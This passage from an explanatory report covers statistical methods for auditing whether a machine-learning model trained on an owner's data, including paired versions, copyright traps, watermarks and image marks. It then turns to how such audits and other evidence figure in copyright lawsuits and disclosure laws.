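This calculation needs no correction for pages that resemble each other, although in an ordinary audit related pages limit how much evidence one novel can provide. A model that never trained on the novel ranks the two versions of each page the same way whichever one is published. Only the coin flips decide which version that is, and they are independent even if the pages are related. Bartz does need to flip a coin for every page, because with a single flip for the whole novel, the p-value could never be lower than 0.5.

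### A general framework for paired versions

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) uses paired versions of each item to turn any membership score into an audit with a limited false positive rate. For an image, the owner's software adds a faint pattern to make one version and subtracts it to make the other. The software chooses the pattern that makes a standard image network's representations of the two versions differ as much as possible, without changing any pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255. For text, a paraphrasing model writes two versions of each sentence.

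Testing every pair can take many queries, so the auditor tests them in random order and stops once the evidence is strong enough. After each pair, the auditor calculates a confidence interval for the total number of pairs in which the published version scores higher. Ordinary confidence intervals would be misleading, because an auditor who checks often enough will eventually see a run of such pairs by chance. Huang and colleagues use intervals that allow for repeated checking, so the chance that any interval in the sequence is wrong is at most α. The auditor reports that the data was used in training when the lower end of the interval reaches a threshold T.

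A false positive then requires either a wrong interval or at least T pairs out of N that favour the published version by luck. The total chance is below a chosen limit p if α is less than p and

(e^δ / (1 + δ)^(1 + δ))^(N/2) ≤ p − α, where δ = 2T/N − 1

With 1,000 pairs, a p of 5% and an α of 2.5%, T is 562. An auditor who tested all 1,000 pairs and checked the result only once would need 527. T is higher because it allows the auditor to stop early.

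Huang and colleagues ran 20 trials in each setting. When an owner's marked images made up 10% of an image classifier's training set, the audit detected their use in every trial, even if the model returned only a label. The marks lowered the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the marked images made up 1%, the audit detected their use in all 20 trials on two image collections, but in only 8 on CIFAR-10, where the model memorised less. The audit never reported use when the developer had used none of the images.

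The framework also worked on language models. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 10,000 sentences, 1,000 of them marked. After one pass through the data, the audit detected use in all 20 trials on each of three datasets, after testing about 290 to 390 pairs on average. After three passes, about 12 pairs were enough. The researchers expect similar results for a model's main training but could not afford to test this. The signal would probably be much weaker there, since the marked sentences would be a far smaller share of the data.

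To convince a third party, the owner has to show that the secret versions existed before the audit. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could later write alternatives that are harder for any model to predict. Huang and colleagues suggest that the owner deposit a cryptographic commitment before publication, which is a code that fixes both versions without revealing them. The commitment doesn't prove that the coin was fair, because an owner could still publish the more predictable version every time. Letting the third party make the random choice would prevent that.

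### Kinds of mark

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried a similar method with text. They generated sequences of 25 to 100 tokens, inserted a different one into each of 7,500 books, and had the books included in the training data of a new 1.3-billion-parameter model, which trained on 3 trillion tokens in total. On books without traps, two existing tests for whether a book was in the training data had AUCs of only 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

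Traps helped only if they were long and the book contained many copies. The best score was the model's loss divided by a reference model's loss. With 1,000 copies, it had an AUC of 0.557 for traps of 25 tokens and 0.748 for traps of 100. With 100 copies of the longer traps, the AUC was 0.639. But 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the experiment, so a novelist could not print them all. A news site could spread the copies over its articles in invisible code, and Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collected a trap hidden this way.

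An AUC of 0.748 is too low to tell whether a model was trained on one particular book, but it can be enough for a group of books. A publisher could put a different trap in each of 50 books and keep one random alternative to each trap unpublished. If a model was trained on the books, the published trap should score higher than its alternative in about 37 of them, which would give a p-value of about 0.0005.

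A *statistical watermark* changes how often certain words appear. A secret key divides a language model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and the owner uses the model to write text that slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on enough of this text also produces more green words than expected. The auditor needs only generated text to detect this, so the mark suits chatbots that don't reveal probabilities. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about 9 green words contains 28, which has a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of happening by chance.

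That calculation assumes the words are independent, which may not be true if the model repeats itself. An owner who drew the key at random from 1,000 possible keys could instead count the green words under each key and use the rank test. The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. Zhang and colleagues note that detection works with as little as 5% of the training text watermarked, but one novel is a tiny fraction of a large model's training data. The method also requires a language model to write the text, which few novelists would want.

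*LexiMark*, the method of German and colleagues, replaces up to five of the rarest words in each sentence with even rarer synonyms, such as "speedy" for "quick". As in the word-ranking audit, rare words make training easier to detect. In a test on book excerpts, the audit needed 6 marked records on each side to reach an average p-value below 0.05, compared with about 40 unmarked ones. Some substitutions change the meaning, as when "argued" replaces "discussed".

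For images, *Anonymity Unveiled* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2025) proposes *MembershipTracker*, which blends all of a person's photos with the same random pattern of coloured stripes and adds faint noise. The auditor then compares the model's average loss on these photos with that on other people's photos, marked with other random patterns. In the main experiments, the audit detected every contributor without flagging any of 5,000 simulated non-contributors. If those 5,000 were independent, the false positive rate could still be as high as 0.06%.

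The method also worked on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. The researchers simulated 1,000 people who each marked 125 images, and the audit detected all 1,000 people with no false positives. Halving the number of images per person made no difference, but with 32 images each, detection fell to just over 75% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Huang and colleagues' paired-version method performed considerably worse when Chen and Pattabiraman tested it with similarly small shares of marked data.

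Neither LexiMark nor MembershipTracker uses Lemma 1. Both compare the owner's data with other marked data that the model hasn't trained on, so a poorly matched comparison set can still cause false positives. Small changes would fix this. A writer could prepare two sets of synonyms and flip a coin for each page to choose which one to use. A photographer could rank the published stripe pattern against 999 unused patterns applied to the same photos.

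| Mark | Share of training data marked | Access needed | Detection and error rates | Cleaning and deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired images | 1% to 10% | Labels | 8 to 20 of 20 trials at 1%, all at 10%; false positive rate below 5% | Random noise hides the marks but harms the model |
| Paired sentences | 10% of fine-tuning data | Losses | All 20 trials; false positive rate below 5% | No repeated text to remove |
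| Copyright traps | Books with traps: under 0.04% of tokens | Losses | AUC up to 0.75 | Removing repeated passages deletes them |
| Statistical watermark | 5% | Generated text | High confidence; the test sets the false positive rate | No repeated text to remove; rewording probably weakens it |
| LexiMark | All fine-tuning data in the main tests | Probabilities | 17% to 91% of records at a 5% false positive rate, against 9% to 48% unmarked | Survives random synonym changes but not targeted ones |
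| MembershipTracker | 0.005% to 0.1% per person | Class probabilities; labels in one test | All contributors, with no false positives among 5,000 | Survives moderate image changes; a filter trained on similar marks finds them |

### Removing the marks

A developer who removes a mark makes the audit more likely to miss data that was used in training. The false positive rate doesn't rise, because Lemma 1 applies to any model that never trained on the mark.

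Ordinary data cleaning is the main threat to copyright traps. Most developers remove duplicate documents, which leaves the traps in place. Removing repeated passages within documents would delete nearly all the copies, but it takes much more computing power. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes avoiding this with "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from each other. Developers also filter out text that looks like gibberish. Meeus and colleagues found that common filters of this kind did not affect their traps, though many other filters remain untested. The AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to 0.8 for the least predictable, but the least predictable traps are presumably also the easiest to filter out.

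A developer who knows about the marks can do more to remove them. Replacing random words with synonyms lowered LexiMark's AUC by only 2% to 6%, depending on the score, but replacing the rarest words with more common synonyms lowered it to the level of unmarked text. Training a Llama 3 model further on a different dataset had less effect, lowering the AUC from 0.97 to 0.91 for marked text and from 0.79 to 0.73 for unmarked text.

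MembershipTracker's marks are visible on close inspection, and a standard tool for spotting unusual images identified marked images with an AUC of 0.81. Fainter marks lowered the AUC to 0.63. When only one person had marked their photos, the audit still worked after the model was trained further on clean images. When 25 people had marked theirs, further training on 20,000 clean images left the audit able to detect all of them only at a false positive rate of 43%. This training did not reduce the model's accuracy.

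Huang and colleagues tried several ways to defeat their own audit of image classifiers. Adding enough noise during training cut detection to 2 of 20 trials when the model returned only labels and the auditor didn't know the correct ones, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 74% to 64%. They concluded that a developer could not avoid detection without harming the model. That now looks too optimistic, because *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems* (Huang, 2026) presents AcidWash, a tool that cleans marked training data and reduces detection while keeping the model useful. If the developer had reason to look for marks, a negative result is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the marked data.

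### Limits of marking

Marks can't protect work that is already public. Bartz could mark a new edition of her debut, but a developer could train on a copy of the old edition instead, and the audit would not detect it.

The mark also must not spread to other pages. Lemma 1 fails if the owner's choice of mark changes anything else the model trains on, as in the Harry Potter example. A hidden string of random characters largely avoids this problem because nobody has a reason to quote it. Writing two visible versions of a page and publishing one is riskier, because readers may quote the published version online. An author can reduce this risk by varying only sentences that readers are unlikely to quote.

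If another site copies a whole page, including its hidden code, a positive result still shows that the model was trained on a marked copy, but not where the developer got that copy.

A positive result applies only to marked copies. A positive result for a marked novel doesn't show that the model trained on the author's earlier books, and one for 50 marked pages doesn't show that it trained on the other 250. To test each book separately, a publisher has to mark every one, using a new random draw for each.

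## Using an audit in a court or regulatory case

In the main disputes over training data so far, the evidence that the data was used has been company records, admissions and passages that models reproduced. No ruling in the table is known to have relied on a statistical membership test. An expert may have run one in the OpenAI litigation, where part of the evidence is under seal.

| Case | What showed that the data was used | Position in early December 2026 |
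|---|---|---|
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (US) | The company's records and admissions | Judge approved a settlement in July 2026 |
| *Kadrey v. Meta* (US) | The company's records and admissions | Judge ruled for Meta on training in June 2025 |
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (US) | A comparison of the training documents with the originals, and an expert's concession | Appeals court has ruled against Ross |
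| News publishers and authors v. OpenAI (US) | Training files and company records | Fair use ruling awaited |
| *GEMA v. OpenAI* (Germany) | Song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced | Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025 |
| *GEMA v. Suno* (Germany) | Songs that the music generator reproduced | Court ruled for GEMA in July 2026 |
| *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (UK) | The developer's admission that it used some Getty images | Getty lost on copyright in November 2025 and has appealed |

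### Records and admissions

In Bartz's case, the payout depended on how Anthropic obtained the books, which a membership test could not have shown. According to the Associated Press article *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), the court found that training on the books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongly obtained millions of them from pirate websites. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. A model trained on a pirated copy of *The Lost Night* would give the same scores as one trained on a purchased copy, so only records of how Anthropic got its files could show which it used.

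In the Getty case, Stability AI admitted that it had trained its image generator on at least some of Getty's pictures, but Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. The High Court then rejected the remaining copyright claim because it found that the model doesn't store copies of the pictures. Getty has taken its case to the Court of Appeal (see *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons).

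The judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* used a method similar to a group audit, but on documents instead of a model. Ross, a legal research start-up, had trained its search tool on memos of legal questions and answers. Thomson Reuters said the questions copied its headnotes, short summaries of points of law. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the judge compared 2,830 questions with the headnotes and the underlying judicial opinions, and found strong circumstantial evidence of copying for 2,243 headnotes. The opinions worked like comparison data, because if a question matched the headnote's wording but not the opinion's, their shared subject could not explain the match. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit has since ruled against Ross, while stressing that the case did not involve generative AI.

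### Searching the training data

In the lawsuits against OpenAI, the claimants gained access to the training data itself. The New York Times first asked for it in February 2024, according to a motion for sanctions by the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the Times. OpenAI told the court that September that it had no tools to search its datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a room in San Francisco where the publishers could inspect the data on laptops that OpenAI provided, and the court ordered one. The publishers now allege that OpenAI could search the data all along, citing a company witness's testimony in April 2026. OpenAI accuses them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

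The main dispute is now whether the training was lawful. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) describes fair use as the key issue before the judge. In the authors' part of the litigation, the judge will rule based on facts both sides have agreed on, according to *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (Authors Guild, 2026).

The publishers still need to know which articles OpenAI used, because they are asking for damages per article. They assert rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A group audit could support the claim that OpenAI used some of them, but it wouldn't reliably identify which ones. If OpenAI had used none of the works, a single-record test with a 1% false positive rate would still flag about 108,000. Searching the files avoids these false positives.

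A claimant's case has to survive early dismissal before the claimant can search anything the developer holds. In August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a direct infringement claim by a group of authors, and Morgante (2025) asked in *Hidden Details of AI Training Data Set Creates Dilemma* how copyright holders could prove that their work was used when developers keep their datasets secret. The news site Raw Story's case against OpenAI was also dismissed, but on December 4, 2026 an appeals court revived it, finding that the publisher had plausibly shown a right to sue. The court did not rule on the merits (Raw Story, 2026).

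An audit may be most useful at this early stage, when a claimant needs grounds for asking to see the data. Rosenblat (2025) ran one on OpenAI's models outside any lawsuit, using books from the technical publisher O'Reilly Media. GPT-4o recognised passages from behind the paywall better than the publisher's free samples, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did the reverse. The smaller GPT-4o Mini scored about 0.5 on both, despite having the same cutoff date as GPT-4o. Rosenblat used this comparison to check for changes in language over time, but a small model may be too weak to reveal them.

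### Passages that a model reproduces

A long passage reproduced word for word can be much stronger evidence than a membership score. Suppose a chatbot without web access receives the first sentence of a chapter and continues with the next 50 tokens exactly as printed. If a model that had never trained on the book gave each token a probability of 0.25, the chance of producing the whole passage would be

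0.25⁵⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰

Even after a million attempts, the chance of a single success would be about 10⁻²⁴. But if the passage consisted of stock phrases and each token had a probability of 0.9, the model would produce it about once in 200 attempts. The passage therefore has to be hard to predict as well as long. The prompt should be short, because one that contains or describes much of the text supplies part of the answer. Zhang and colleagues, who argue that ordinary membership tests can't prove a model was trained on particular data, accept this kind of extraction as sound evidence.

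The Munich Regional Court reasoned in a similar way in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The court concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance. It later ruled against Suno over six songs. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court treated Suno's model as containing copies because people could get the originals out of it, which contradicts the British ruling in the Getty case.

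Even if a model reproduces a text, that still doesn't show where the developer got it. The model may have trained on a pirated copy, a licensed one or long quotations on other websites. A chatbot with web access may also have fetched the page. OpenAI says the publishers confuse training with its browsing feature, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). An auditor should therefore switch off web access. The auditor should also keep a record of every prompt and answer, including failed attempts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to order the Times to hand over the prompts behind an exhibit of copied articles.

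Most training data can't be extracted in this way. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, training on a document once raised its log-likelihood by 0.0221 nats per token. Over 50 tokens, that gain makes the exact passage about three times as likely, so a probability of 10⁻³⁰ becomes 3 × 10⁻³⁰. A model usually can't recite a text until it has trained on many copies. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, there was no real dispute that Meta had trained on the authors' books, but even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words from any book.

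Ordinary conversations reveal even less, because few users ask for the text of an old article. OpenAI says its expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, but the publishers object that the company deleted or replaced many of the relevant ones. Filters can also hide what a model has memorised. In March 2026 a judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output records from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Failure to extract a book is therefore very weak evidence that the developer didn't use it.

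General research on extraction shows that some models can recite some texts, but this doesn't establish whether a particular model was trained on a particular novel. Carlini (2025), in *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, worries that lawyers cite the same papers to argue both that models infringe copyright and that they don't.

### What developers have to disclose

Some laws require developers to describe their training data publicly, but only in terms of datasets and websites. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of earlier models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

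The template asks developers to name large public datasets and describe their other sources. They list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content they collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A novelist's site would probably be too small to appear. A major newspaper's site might appear, but the list wouldn't show which articles the developer collected or kept.

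Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must state the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued to block the law shortly before the requirement began.

Neither law requires a list of books, authors or patients, but an author can still benefit if a developer names a collection whose contents are known. If a summary named the pirated collection in which Bartz found her debut, she would have good evidence of use without any statistical test. A patient would learn much less, since a statement that a dataset contains personal information doesn't reveal whose. EU data protection law lets people ask a company whether it holds data about them, but a developer may reply that it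 can't identify individuals in its training data.

A published summary gives a regulator a specific claim to check. If a developer says it used no customer data from a certain service, the regulator could ask that service for records and use them to audit the model.

### A neutral arbiter

In a dispute, the developer may not want to share its model, and the claimant may not want to share unpublished text. In Maini and colleagues' arrangement, a trusted third party runs dataset inference, so the claimant never needs the weights and the developer doesn't need to see the unpublished texts before the test. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the third party could get the model's losses through a court order. The third party should still run the usual checks on the comparison set and confirm that the model supplied is the one in dispute.

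European regulators already have some of the powers needed to audit a model's training data. When a developer's documents are not enough to assess whether it has met its duties, the AI Act allows the Commission to evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and demand access to the model. The Commission could use these powers to check the developer's summary of training content.

If the training files still exist, searching them is better than any arbiter's test, so the test is more valuable when files are missing or incomplete. According to the publishers' motion, authors also planned to accuse OpenAI of destroying data related to books. In a dispute like that, some of the remaining evidence may be in the model itself.

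A developer could weaken that evidence by rewording texts before training. Ertan and colleagues tested this on a fine-tuned Llama model with three billion parameters. Their best single-record test, which uses a reference model, had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.92 on five kinds of text after ordinary training. With reworded training data, the AUCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.75. Also removing names, numbers and dates lowered them further, to between 0.57 and 0.63.

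Their objection to relying on membership tests alone in court applies most directly to tests of single texts, since they didn't test pooled audits. By the pooling formula, a test with an AUC of 0.57 would still have an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level if its results were pooled over about 200 independent records on each side. They also assume that the judge can't see the training data, but the OpenAI sandbox shows that this isn't always true.

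### What an audit report should state

US federal judges use standards from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) to decide whether to admit expert evidence. Among other things, they consider whether others can test the method and its known or potential error rate. An audit report therefore has to describe the whole procedure. The table gives entries for an invented audit of a newspaper.

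| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Group | 1,000 subscriber-only articles from the month before the developer's stated cutoff date, excluding agency stories |
| Question | Did either of the developer's two models train on any of these articles, in any version? |
| Access | Losses that a court-appointed arbiter calculated on the versions in public use on a given date |
| Comparison data | 1,000 subscriber-only articles from the month after the cutoff; a blind classifier's AUC was 0.51 |
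| Test fixed in advance | Loss corrected with a named reference model; a permutation test that keeps articles about the same event together; plan filed with the court before the first query |
| Error rate | With a threshold of 0.005, 6 positives in 1,000 trial audits of unseen articles, and none on three models released before the articles |
| Number of tests run | Two, one per model, each with a threshold of 0.005 to keep the overall rate at 1% |
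| Result | p = 0.002 for the larger model and 0.30 for the smaller |
| Alternative explanations | Other sites quoted some articles; the stated cutoff may be wrong; the news changed between the two months |

The auditor should attach the texts, scores and code, under a confidentiality order if necessary, so that the other side's expert can repeat the test. The report should also list abandoned analyses, since each extra test makes a false positive more likely. For the smaller model, the report should state the smallest share of articles whose use the audit could reliably have detected.
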